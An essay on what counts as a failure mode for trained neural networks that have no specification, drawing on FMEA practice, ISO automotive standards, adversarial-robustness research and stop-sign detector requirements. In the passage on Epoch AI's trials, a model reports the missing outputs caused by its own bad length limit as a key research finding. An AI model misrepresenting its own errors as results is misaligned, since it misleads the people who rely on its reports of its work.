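# What counts as a failure mode when a learned model has no specification

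## How failure mode and effects analysis defines failure

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method that engineers use to work out how a product could go wrong before it reaches its users. They divide the system into parts, list the ways in which each part can fail to do its job, and trace what each failure would do to the rest of the system. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, date the first guideline to November 9, 1949, when the US military issued a procedure numbered MIL-P-1629. They describe the method as the most widely used reliability analysis in the early stages of product development. (They write FMECA, with a C for criticality, but engineers now often treat the two names as the same.)

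Failure mode and effects analysis assumes that someone can state what each part is for, as they can for a relay or a pump. This is harder for a trained neural network, because developers often use one when nobody has managed to write down the rule the part should follow. An analyst therefore has to decide what would count as failure before listing the ways such a network can fail.

### One row of the worksheet

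The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely et al., 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a system that pumps fluid into a pressure tank. The pump gets its power through a relay called K2, an electrically operated switch whose metal contacts close when current flows through a coil and spring apart when the current stops. The pump needs 60 seconds to pressurize the tank. A pressure switch then cuts the current to K2's coil, the contacts open, and the pump loses power. If the contacts have jammed, welded together or corroded shut, the pump keeps running and the tank ruptures.

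Vesely and colleagues use the example to teach fault trees, which start from the rupture and work back to its causes. FMEA runs the other way, from the part to the system, and the same facts fill one row of its worksheet:

| Item | Function | Failure mode | Cause | Local effect | System effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay K2 | Open the contacts and cut power to the pump when the coil loses current | Contacts fail to open | Contacts jam, weld or corrode shut | Pump keeps running past 60 seconds | Tank ruptures |

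A part's function is what it is meant to do. A failure is the loss of the ability to do it as required, and a failure mode is one distinct way of failing. K2 can also fail to close, which has its own row and a much less dramatic outcome, in which the pump never starts and the tank stays empty.

The tank system also has a timer that serves as an emergency stop if the pressure switch sticks. But the timer works by cutting the current to K2's coil, so it doesn't help if K2's contacts have welded together. With the failure probabilities Vesely and colleagues assume, K2 alone accounts for 86 percent of the chance of a rupture. They report that students' most common mistake is to jump straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, which makes them miss K2. An analyst who checks the parts one at a time is less likely to miss it.

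An event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which part of the system the analyst is studying. In a fuel system that Vesely and colleagues describe, "valve unable to open" is an effect for the engineer studying the valve's actuator, a failure mode for the engineer studying the valve, and a cause for the engineer in charge of the whole subsystem. Quality Digest explains that analysts who follow the car industry's current handbook place the failure mode at the level they are studying, its effect one level up and its cause one level down.

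Separating the modes also changes the estimated chance of system failure. Vesely and colleagues take two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure brought down the system, the chance of losing it would be about 2 in 1,000. But 90 percent of the failures are "open" failures, in which one amplifier stops working and the other carries on. Another 5 percent are short circuits, which always bring the system down. The last 5 percent are a mixture of 28 rarer modes, which they treat as equally serious as a precaution. Only a tenth of each amplifier's failures are therefore counted as bringing down the system, which lowers the estimate to 2 in 10,000.

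### Severity, occurrence and detection

A worksheet for a real product can run to hundreds of rows, so the team needs some way to decide which to work on first. The traditional way is to rate each row from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity (S) is the worst realistic effect on the system, with 10 for major injury or death on one of the scales that Haugen and Rausand reproduce. Occurrence (O) is how often the failure mode happens. Detection (D) runs in the direction that beginners tend not to expect: 1 means that checks will almost certainly catch the problem before the product reaches the customer, and 10 means that they will not or cannot. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

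RPN = S × O × D

In Haugen and Rausand's worked example, a design starts with ratings of 7 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which multiply to 280. The engineers then revise the design, lowering severity to 5 and detection to 4, which reduces the product by 43 percent to 160.

Haugen and Rausand warn that the number "has no clear meaning". Each team defines the ranks in its own way, so companies can hardly compare results. Multiplying the ranks can also give failures of very different severity the same number. Suppose a team gives the K2 row a 10 for severity, a 2 for occurrence and an 8 for detection. The result is again 160, so a ruptured tank ties with a failure of severity 5, which on the same injury scale may mean no more than setting off an alarm. The car industry has since moved away from the RPN. The US-based Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) lists "Action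 Priority" tables as the replacement on its web page *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*.

A team identifies a failure mode before rating it. The team can estimate how often K2 fails to open because anyone can tell whether K2 opened. When people cannot tell whether a failure has happened, they cannot count failures, and the occurrence rating is a guess.

### Seven ways for a function to fail

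In June 2019 AIAG (2019) and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their separate FMEA manuals into one handbook. Analysts who follow it analyze functions in the third step and failures after that (VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). The handbook also lists seven types of failure. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) reproduces this list and then adapts it to AI components. The right-hand column below applies the seven types to an imaginary pump that must start within 2 seconds after the command and deliver 10 liters a minute, plus or minus half a liter.

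| Type | Typical sign | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| No function | Does not work, or stops suddenly | 0 liters a minute |
| Partial function | Performs below the requirement | 6 liters a minute |
| Degraded function | Loses performance over time | 10 liters a minute when new, 7 after a year |
| Intermittent function | Starts and stops at random | Flow jumps between 10 and 0 |
| Unintended function | Runs without a command, or at the wrong time | 10 liters a minute with the switch off |
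| Exceeding function | Goes above the acceptable limit | 14 liters a minute |
| Delayed function | Starts after the intended interval | 10 liters a minute, but only after 5 seconds |

The last two types are new in the 2019 edition, and the list is not meant to be exhaustive. Engineers use it as a prompt, going through the seven types for each function and asking what each would look like.

Every entry in the pump column is in liters, minutes or seconds because the requirement uses those units. Campean and colleagues quote a practitioners' saying that "the failure modes are measured in the same unit as the function". The same rule applies to K2, whose contacts should open once the tank reaches pressure, which takes 60 seconds. Vesely and colleagues define the fault as contacts that stay closed for more than 60 seconds.

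The rule only works if the function includes a number. If the pump's requirement were just "supply water", most of the table would become ambiguous. Six liters a minute could be a partial function or perfectly adequate, and 14 could be excessive or generous. Only zero would still clearly be a failure. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) makes a similar point: people may argue at length about whether a new aircraft that flies lower and carries less than planned is a success, but there is little to argue about if it crashes. Complete failure is usually easy to define, but partial failure is harder because performance varies continuously and somebody has to set a limit.

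Campean and colleagues also conclude that engineers must specify the function at least far enough to quantify its requirements. They add that when no one has set a limit on lateness, engineers tend to grade a delay by the harm it does, and so use the effect to define the failure mode. They advise against this because it can bias how engineers judge effects. They want the specification to include a target time and a grading of delays.

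A specification here means a written statement of the function that is precise enough to determine whether a given output complies. It does not always need a continuous scale. K2's contacts are either open or closed, and its specification is precise because it ties one of those states to whether current flows in the coil, which anyone can check.

### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers have their own vocabulary for how things go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a causal chain from fault to error to failure. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, meaning service that carries out the system's function. Because the standard is the function itself, a system can satisfy a faulty specification and still fail. An error is the part of the system's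 total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error.

Suppose a programmer types the wrong conversion factor into a routine that an engine controller seldom runs. The fault is dormant until some input calls the routine, which then computes a wrong fuel quantity and stores it in memory. That stored value is the error. If another routine overwrites it before anything uses it, or a backup computer outvotes it, the controller does not fail. If the value reaches the fuel valve, the controller has failed. For the engine that contains the controller, this failure is a fault, which can lead to an error and then a failure of the engine.

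Much of this carries over to the worksheet. The fault corresponds roughly to the cause column, and Avižienis and colleagues use "service failure modes" for the different ways a service can depart from correct service. The K2 row has no column for the error, which comes between the fault and the failure.

Machine-learning researchers use "error" to mean a wrong output, such as when a model takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Avižienis and colleagues would look for failures at the output, and what they call an error usually begins inside a component and may never show. Engineers from the two fields can therefore agree that a network "contains errors" but mean different things. From here on, "error" means, as in machine learning, a difference between one model output and the reference, which is whatever people compare the output with to judge it.

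### What a trained model is

A trained model is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions, which no programmer sets by hand. In a neural network, the input passes through many layers of simple arithmetic that use these numbers. To train one, developers collect examples, such as photographs taken from a moving car, and people label each one, for instance as "limit 50" or "no sign". The training objective is a formula that scores how far the model's outputs are from the labels. A training procedure changes the numbers little by little to improve the score.

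Developers keep some labeled examples, called the test set, out of training. After training, they count how often the model's output differs from the label on these examples. If it differs on 30 of 1,000 images, the error rate is 3 percent.

Safety work often involves two kinds of model, classifiers and detectors. A classifier assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. A detector also locates objects, usually by drawing a box around each one and labeling it with a category, so it can miss an object or draw a box around an empty stretch of road.

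### The empty function column

Suppose an analyst fills in a worksheet for a network that reads speed-limit signs. After the network's name, the next column is for its function. Campean and colleagues fill in this column for such a component, part of a cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the signs. The AI module converts camera images into the speed limit ahead, which has to be one of the limits used in that country, and the distance in meters to where that limit begins. It also has to finish processing each image before the next one arrives. This description is far better than "recognize signs" because it gives units and already lets an analyst record that a reported distance of 80 meters is too long when the sign is 50 meters away.

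K2's entry also gave the condition under which each state is the right one. For the network, that condition would be a description of all the images from which it should report a limit of 50. The description would have to settle what to do with a sign half covered in snow, a sign that applies only to the exit lane, and a "50" sticker on the back of a truck. Somebody can look up the legal limit on a particular road and check one output against it, but that does not show whether the network should have been able to read the limit from the image it received. Nobody has the general description, and if the developers had it, they could have programmed it directly.

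The developers of a model that reads speed-limit signs have labels for some images, a training objective and a test-set score, but none of these is a functional requirement of the kind the worksheet calls for. Haugen and Rausand tell analysts to define a failure mode as the nonfulfillment of the requirements for the function they have listed. If the function column is blank, or holds only a phrase such as "read speed-limit signs correctly", the analyst has no requirement from which to derive the failure modes.

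## Whether a component without a specification can fail

A skeptic could take the blank function column as a sign that FMEA does not apply to trained networks at all. The argument is short:

1. A component fails when it deviates from its specified function.
2. Developers use a trained network where nobody can specify the function.
3. So a trained network cannot fail, and FMEA has nothing to list.

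The conclusion is hard to accept when a car has just driven into a pedestrian, so at least one of the premises should be re-examined.

### Whether anyone can write the function down

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suspect that recognizing a pedestrian is "inherently unspecifiable". (ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems that could hurt someone if they malfunction.) A car has to sort what its cameras record into human categories, which people can define only partly by rules and partly by examples. A rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall would catch some mistakes, but it would not catch a mailbox classified as a pedestrian, because mailboxes are also less than 9 feet tall.

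Salay and colleagues credit the idea to *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, a 2012 paper by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers from Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD. The paper compares airbags with systems that have to interpret traffic. The engineers who design an airbag controller have a crude but complete rule, which is to open the airbag when the acceleration in a certain direction exceeds a threshold. The rule gives an output for every input, so a tester can check any of them. The developers of a camera system have only samples, perhaps thousands of hours of driving with a classification for each scene. Spanfelner and colleagues call such samples a "partial specification" because they leave open what the system should do with every other scene.

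They illustrate the problem with a straight line that closely fits a few samples from a sine wave. If all the samples lie between x = 0 and x = 0.2, the line y = x stays within 1 percent of the sine there, so a developer can't tell from the samples which of the two is right. At x = 3, however, the line gives 3 and the sine gives 0.14.

Before training, developers can check every one of a network's neurons, the small units of arithmetic that make it up. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that this only establishes that each neuron works as a neuron should. It gives no evidence that the trained network will make the car brake for the right things.

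Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), engineers at the car-parts maker Denso, reach a similar conclusion in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*. They find that trained models lack two documents that engineers normally rely on, a requirements specification and a design specification. The requirements specification is missing because developers usually collect one pool of data and split it into a training set and a test set. A good test score then means that the network does well on data like its training data, but developers either don't know how that data relates to real roads or assume that the two are alike. The design specification is missing because training sets the network's parameters, which no engineer could choose by hand. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that developers specify the test data first and treat it as the requirement, which would fill part of the gap.

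The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as the specification of a learned component. It adds that this specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Taken literally, the description has the odd consequence that a network that classifies deer as bushes complies with its specification if the people who labeled the training images marked deer as bushes.

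The claim that nobody can write down a full rule for such a network is well supported, but the network can still have a purpose. Salay and colleagues note that a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete, though abstract, and that engineers can trace it to the harm it should prevent. Engineers cannot, however, derive from it a requirement that determines whether the output for a given image is right.

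### Whether failure requires a specification

Avižienis and colleagues hold that a system can satisfy a faulty specification and still fail. Its function must therefore be something other than its specification, so a system without a specification can still have a function.

Spanfelner and colleagues describe an airbag case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009. An airbag should open in an accident and stay closed otherwise. No sensor measures directly whether an accident is happening, so the designers used acceleration instead. A pothole then produced as much acceleration as an accident would, and the airbag opened. The controller had done exactly what its designers specified. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, a development can be "completely correct with respect to the requirements" and still miss its safety goals.

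If failure means that a component does not do what it is meant to do, the skeptic's argument no longer works. A network that misses a pedestrian in plain view fails, even though nobody can define "pedestrian". The drawback of this broader definition is that people have to judge what the component was meant to do. That is easy with the airbag, since everyone agrees that a pothole is not an accident, but it will be harder with images on which reasonable people disagree.

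### Whether software can malfunction

Some philosophers have a different reason to doubt that a trained network can malfunction. They accept that software has a function, but hold that it cannot malfunction in the way hardware does. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, start from two ways ordinary products go wrong. In a dysfunction, an individual item does its job less reliably or less well than people can reasonably expect from items of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth starts the car most of the time, but less reliably than other motors of its type. In a misfunction, the item does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, as when a film camera takes good pictures but overheats.

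All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so no copy can be less reliable than the others. If a scratched CD-ROM corrupts one copy, Floridi and colleagues blame the hardware, and they attribute everything else to design. Suppose a programmer means to write x * y but writes x + y. Given 3 and 4, the program returns 7 instead of 12. On their account it has not malfunctioned, because its function is now addition, and it adds correctly. They also classify a 2008 update to the online game EVE Online as a design error, because every copy had the same defect. The update used the name of one of the operating system's startup files and left several thousand computers unable to start.

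They allow one exception, which is that a whole type of program can misfunction compared with a similar program. They imagine a word processor that restarts whenever a user types from left to right, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a competing product handles the same steps correctly.

At first sight, this applies to trained networks too. A network's adjustable numbers, called weights, are stored in a file. Cars with the same file and sound hardware will compute the same output from the same image. If the network does not detect wild boar, it misses them in every car, even though every multiplication is correct. Floridi and colleagues would presumably call this the faithful execution of a bad design.

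The point matters less for FMEA than it seems to, because engineers use the method during development to find bad designs. Floridi and colleagues discuss a type of ballpoint pen that writes very poorly on most paper. They call it badly designed and do not say that it dysfunctions, though they are also reluctant to say that it functions properly. An analyst does not have to choose between these words, and can enter "writes poorly" as the failure mode and the bad design as its cause. In *Miscomputation* (2013), Fresco and Primiero had themselves treated malfunction as only one of the ways a computation can go wrong.

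It is also unclear what counts as a network's design. In the x + y case, somebody wrote a line of code that anyone can read, but nobody wrote the network's weights. If the weights are the design, the network is right whatever it outputs, but if the design is "detect animals on the road", the network departs from it each time it misses a boar. Floridi and colleagues themselves want engineers to check whether an algorithm satisfies its specification and whether the specification fulfills the intention behind it, so they recognize a standard beyond the code.

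Their comparison between items of one type may even work for networks. As Salay and colleagues note, training can produce different results from the same training set. Suppose a team trains ten networks in the same way on the same data, and one misses far more animals than the other nine. If the training recipe is the type and each network is an item of that type, that one dysfunctions by Floridi and colleagues' definition. But the comparison only identifies a network that does worse than the others, so it can't identify a problem that all ten share, such as ignoring boar.

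In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) reject the argument even for ordinary software. They argue that it rests on two untenable assumptions: that engineers have complete control over a machine's behavior through the software they write, and that software is a self-contained unit. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people and processes are involved in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary without a hardware failure or a design error. The assumption of complete control looks weaker still for weights that no engineer chose. In a summary of the paper, De Haas also warns that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed and why, which is a difficulty for anyone filling in a worksheet.

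Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, judges correctness by the requirements that a system's various users converge on in a given setting, rather than by the designer's intentions. On this account, if drivers and carmakers all rely on a detector to find animals, it can malfunction by missing one, whatever its developers intended. This suits products whose uses change after release, but it is awkward for an FMEA team, which needs the requirements before release and would have to predict them and revise the worksheet later.

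### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 26262 defines a hazard, as Salay and colleagues quote it, as "a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". A detector that ignores boar may have no broken part and no programming error, so the danger it creates can fall outside that definition. Spanfelner and colleagues argued in 2012 that the next edition should cover such weaknesses, which they called functional insufficiencies. They wrote that excluding them would mean excluding the airbag as well.

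The automotive industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming that can lead to such a hazard. The specification may be incomplete or wrong, or a component may not be capable enough to meet it. A triggering condition is a circumstance in operation that exposes the insufficiency.

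Suppose developers train an obstacle detector on images of cars, pedestrians, cyclists, deer and cattle, but no wild boar. A boar steps onto the road, the detector reports nothing, and the car does not brake. The camera and the processor are working, and the network has computed exactly what its weights determine. The insufficiency is the detector's inability to respond to boar, which it already had when the car left the factory. The boar on the road is the triggering condition. Where there are no boar, the same car could drive for years without anyone noticing the insufficiency.

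If a detector misses a boar, the developers' written requirements determine whether this is an insufficiency of specification or of performance. If the requirements list cars, pedestrians, cyclists, deer and cattle, the specification is insufficient because it omits boar. If they include "any animal heavier than 20 kilograms", they cover the boar and the detector's performance is insufficient. The detector's weights can be identical in both cases, but in the first case the team has to change the requirements as well as the detector.

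An insufficiency can also make a car act when it should not. Spanfelner and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that relies on a radar that cannot measure height. The system may misidentify a soda can or a manhole cover as a car and brake in front of following traffic.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies both approaches to AI. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies with a model of their causes. ISO 21448 is for functions that depend on awareness of the situation around the vehicle, but ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems outside that scope, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its own performance.

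The two approaches can give different answers about the same feature. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, analyzes a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the perception software mistakes a similar nearby road for a motorway, the system offers to take over the steering. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit something.

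Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues rate the unintended activation 2 out of 3 for severity, 2 out of 4 for how often the situation arises, and 2 out of 3 for how hard it is to control. This combination falls into the class "quality management", which carries no special safety requirements. They also note that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. Under ISO 21448, they rate both severity and controllability at 2. Because both ratings are above zero, the team has to assess the remaining risk.

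Abbaspour and colleagues then assume, for their example, that this risk is unacceptably high. The example is good evidence that a hazard can be absent from one analysis and appear in the other, but because the risk level is assumed, it doesn't show how dangerous the feature is. They recommend FMEA among other methods for analyzing AI models, and also mention a "functional insufficiency effect analysis", which is also bottom-up.

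Salay and colleagues had already concluded, for a simpler reason, that FMEA would still apply. They argue that any flaw in a network or its training set can only raise the error rate, so the only type of failure is an incorrect output for some input. This answers the skeptic's objection that there was nothing to list, but a worksheet with one row is of little use. "Incorrect output" covers both a missed boar and a missed plastic bag, so a team could not give them different severity ratings.

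### Three cases compared

The different views are easier to compare on specific cases. In each case below, the detector misses an animal on the road.

| Why the detector misses the animal | The skeptic's argument | Failure as departure from function | Software cannot malfunction | ISO standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bit flips in the memory that holds the weights | The memory fails, but the network cannot | Failure, with a physical fault as its cause | Hardware malfunction | Malfunction |
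| People mislabeled deer in the training data | No failure | Failure, with a development fault as its cause | Design error | Arguable |
| Nobody foresaw the animal | No failure | Failure, if the function includes avoiding animals | Design error | Functional insufficiency |

The flipped bit causes the least disagreement because the memory has a clear specification, which is to keep the value the developers stored. Salay and colleagues likewise say that a neuron that randomly changes its connections is a conventional fault in the software that runs the network and has little to do with machine learning.

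Mislabeled data are harder to classify. Salay and colleagues count defects in the training set as faults, though of a kind specific to machine learning. That makes sense if the labeling instructions said to mark every deer and somebody ignored them, which is like a programmer's typing error. If the instructions did not mention deer half hidden by branches, it is harder to say that anyone made a mistake, and "functional insufficiency" fits better. In either case, the FMEA row lists a missed deer as the failure mode and the bad labels as the cause.

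A detector can be meant to find boar even if nobody thought of them, although the skeptic's argument is most plausible for such unforeseen animals. People who want a car to avoid animals do not need a list of species in mind. Floridi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which designers overlook a way of using a program. Once the problem is discovered, people say that the program malfunctions, fix it, and add a requirement and a test. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the design was at fault, not the software. The example also suggests that people were judging the program by a standard that nobody had yet written down.

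The National Academies report describes roads as an "open world", where a car can meet new kinds of objects even in the conditions its developers intended. It recommends adding a component that detects novelty, but warns that this component will miss some novelties too. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not distinguish a new animal from familiar ones if they differ only in other features. Developers can test the novelty detector only on novelties they already know about, and they cannot check before release whether these resemble the ones the car will meet.

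This makes an unforeseen animal hard to rate. The occurrence rating is close to a guess, and the detection rating should be near 10, because testing on a set without boar will not show that the detector misses them. The team can still write the row if it starts from what the detector is for. The entry "does not detect a large animal on the road" includes boar even if nobody on the team has thought of them. If the team instead derives its failure modes from the classes in the training data, it will list "misses deer" and "misses cattle" and leave out boar.

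## What an output is compared with when no specification exists

A team that writes "does not detect a large animal on the road" in its worksheet still needs a way to tell whether the detector has failed in this way on a given image. Developers who have no complete specification compare the output with some other reference, which may be the training objective, the labels in a test set, what people can do, a rule that covers part of the task, a requirement derived from the rest of the vehicle, or a document that states what the model is for. Each of these references leads to the wrong judgment in some cases.

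### The training objective

The training objective for a classifier usually depends on the probability p that the model gives to the labeled category. A common formula is −ln(p). The penalty is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.67 when p is 0.51 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Any p below 1 brings some penalty, so the formula measures how far an output deviates from the label without setting a threshold for failure.

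A low average penalty does not even guarantee fewer wrong answers. Suppose two models are each tested on whether they detect the stop sign in ten images that all contain one. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on every image, so it gets all ten right with an average penalty of 0.67. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine images and 0.1 on the last, so it misses one stop sign, but its average penalty is only 0.24. An analyst who used the objective as the reference would rate Model B as better, even though it made the only mistake. Model B may well do better on new images.

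### Labels

Comparing an output with a label shows whether the output is right or wrong, which is closer to what a worksheet requires, but the result is only as reliable as the label. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through the development of a traffic-sign detector. People do most of the labeling by hand, and Hawkins expects more mistakes as the labeling team grows and its members' habits diverge.

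One labeling rule in the example requires the box to contain the whole sign, including any hidden part. Suppose a labeler forgets this rule and boxes only the visible half of a sign behind a truck, while the detector boxes the whole sign. Researchers score the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Here the detector gets an IoU of 0.5 instead of a perfect 1 because the labeler made a mistake.

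Labels can also hide a wrong output. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Warning signs for specific wildlife are rare, so the developers merge them into one class to balance the data. If a detector then mistakes one of these signs for another, it doesn't count as an error because they have the same label. This may be harmless if the car should slow down for all of them, but in balancing the data, the developers also changed what counts as an error.

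Even careful labelers sometimes disagree about an image, in which case the test set records only one of their answers.

### What people can do

Vision systems often take over tasks that people normally do, so developers can use human performance as the reference. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into requirements that a computer can check. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either.

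Hu and colleagues first had to find out which changes to an image people tolerate. They showed about 2,000 participants images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one showed a car. Half of the 80,000 answers were for original images and half were for versions with frost, blur, altered brightness or one of five other changes. Hu and colleagues measured each change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1, and looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. This was 0.84 for frost but 0.48 for random shifts in color. On a set of images with much lower resolution, the limit for frost was only 0.61, so a team has to measure the limits again for each kind of image.

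Within these limits, a model's accuracy on the changed images must be at least as high as on the originals. A poor model can meet this requirement. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the image classifier ResNet50 correctly classifies one of three original images and two of six versions with different brightness. It passes because its accuracy is one-third on both sets.

Hu and colleagues also define a requirement that needs no labels, that the model give the same answers on changed images as on the originals. ResNet50 fails it, keeping its answer on all three of the least changed images but on only five of the six overall. A model that gave the same answer to every image would satisfy this requirement perfectly, so a team that used no other would approve a useless model. This is less of a problem for Hu and colleagues, who present reliability as only one aspect of correctness.

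Whether a model fails also depends on the statistical test. When Hu and colleagues added random noise to images, ResNet50's accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. They require 95 percent confidence that accuracy does not drop, so they add 1.645 standard deviations to the measured drop and get an upper bound of 1.45 points. Because this is above zero, the model fails. With that much uncertainty, a model would have to do about 1 point better on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. Failing therefore means only that ResNet50 has not been shown to be reliable under noise, which is a weaker finding than that it is unreliable.

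A human reference also means that mistakes people would make don't count as failures. Hawkins wants the sign detector to be at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a competent human driver. If the fog is so thick that a competent driver would miss the sign, the detector can miss it too without failing by this standard, even though the car still drives through the junction.

A team also has to decide how to grade against a human standard. The research group Epoch AI gave six language models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met on average 65 percent of the points on which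 Epoch would grade an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for revisions on every task if a person had submitted it.

A high average can hide a mistake that spoils the whole piece of work. In a pilot experiment, a leading model set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

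*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar split for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the group's own ranking of AI models, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard. The index compares models only with one another, so a model can rank first and still fall short of that standard.

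### Rules that cover part of the task

The rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall catches some mistakes without defining a pedestrian. Machine-learning researchers have put far more work into another partial rule, which is that a small change to the input must not alter the answer:

For every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

Here f is the model, x is an image it classifies correctly, x′ is a changed version, and ε is the largest change the rule allows. A tester needs a label for x but not for x′, so one labeled image can yield any number of tests.

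The rule comes from research on adversarial examples. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) quotes the broadest accepted definition of an adversarial example, which is an input that an attacker designs to make a model produce an incorrect output. Testers who apply this definition need to know the correct output for the new input, which usually means asking people. Researchers therefore adopted a narrower definition, in which the attacker makes a small change to a correctly classified image and the model's answer changes. This definition assumes that a small change never alters the correct answer.

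Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by changing just 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. A model that correctly changes its answer to "5" breaks the rule.

They also attacked a model whose developers had proved that, for 87 percent of the test images, no change within the limit could make it mislabel the image. The limit allowed each pixel to shift by up to 0.4 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). This is a large change, since a limit of 0.5 would be enough to turn every black-and-white image into the same uniform gray.

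Tramèr and colleagues started from 100 test images and tried to change the digit that people saw without exceeding the limit. They made some changes by hand and others with an automated method, which took the most similar image of a different digit and shifted or rotated it to match. An attempt succeeded if more than 70 percent of the people who labeled the new image agreed on a different digit. The automated changes succeeded 37 percent of the time and the handmade ones 88 percent. On the handmade images, the guaranteed model agreed with people only 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but the property it guaranteed, an unchanged output within the limit, was the wrong one for images whose digit had changed.

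Choosing a smaller ε doesn't solve the problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch. By one common measure, this change is exactly as large as random noise spread over the original photograph, so a limit small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes the noise.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. With a perfect measure, every image of a goldfinch would be closer to other goldfinches than to anything else, so a program could classify a new image by finding its nearest labeled neighbor. Developers who could write down such a measure would no longer need a specification of "goldfinch". Hu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having people set the limit for each kind of change, but these limits are averages over many images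 and may be wrong for a particular one.

The rule gives FMEA one usable failure mode, "answer changes although the object has not", but omits the opposite one, "answer stays the same although the object has changed". Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained to avoid the first were more prone to the second. A team that lists only the first could therefore make a detector worse while its worksheet shows an improvement.

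### Requirements from the surrounding system

Engineers can also work backward from what the vehicle needs. Hawkins does this for stop signs:

1. A safety analysis determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. The number of stop signs that the car will meet in that distance turns this into a permissible probability of missing any one sign.
3. The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, so the engineers decide how many of these frames must contain a detection for the car to respond safely.
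4. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance determine how far away the detections must begin.

Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements (SR):

| Requirement | What the component must do |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95 percent of the frames where one is within 80 meters |
| SR2 | Where there is no stop sign on the planned path, not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame" |
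| SR3 | Locate stop signs within 1.2 meters of their true position |

SR2 matters because a car that brakes for a nonexistent sign may be hit from behind. SR3 matters because a sign in the wrong place may seem to apply to the wrong traffic. For example, a car on the motorway may brake for a sign meant for vehicles leaving it.

With these requirements, the analyst has a unit for each kind of deviation, as with the pump. A car at 50 kilometers an hour takes almost 6 seconds to cover 80 meters, so a camera that takes 30 frames a second photographs the sign about 170 times. Missing the sign in 20 of those frames deviates from SR1, but missing it in only 8 does not. Placing the sign 2 meters too far to the left deviates from SR3.

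SR2 is harder to apply because its wording has two meanings. It may mean that the detector must report no sign in more than 99 percent of frames that contain none. In an hour of driving past no stop signs, the camera takes 108,000 frames, so fewer than 1,080 could contain a false detection. It may also mean that the detector must never report a nonexistent sign with more than 99 percent confidence. The detector could then report one in every frame at 98 percent confidence and still comply. A team would have to choose between these meanings before it could count false detections. The first is the more natural reading because SR1 is also a share of frames, and it is the one used from here on.

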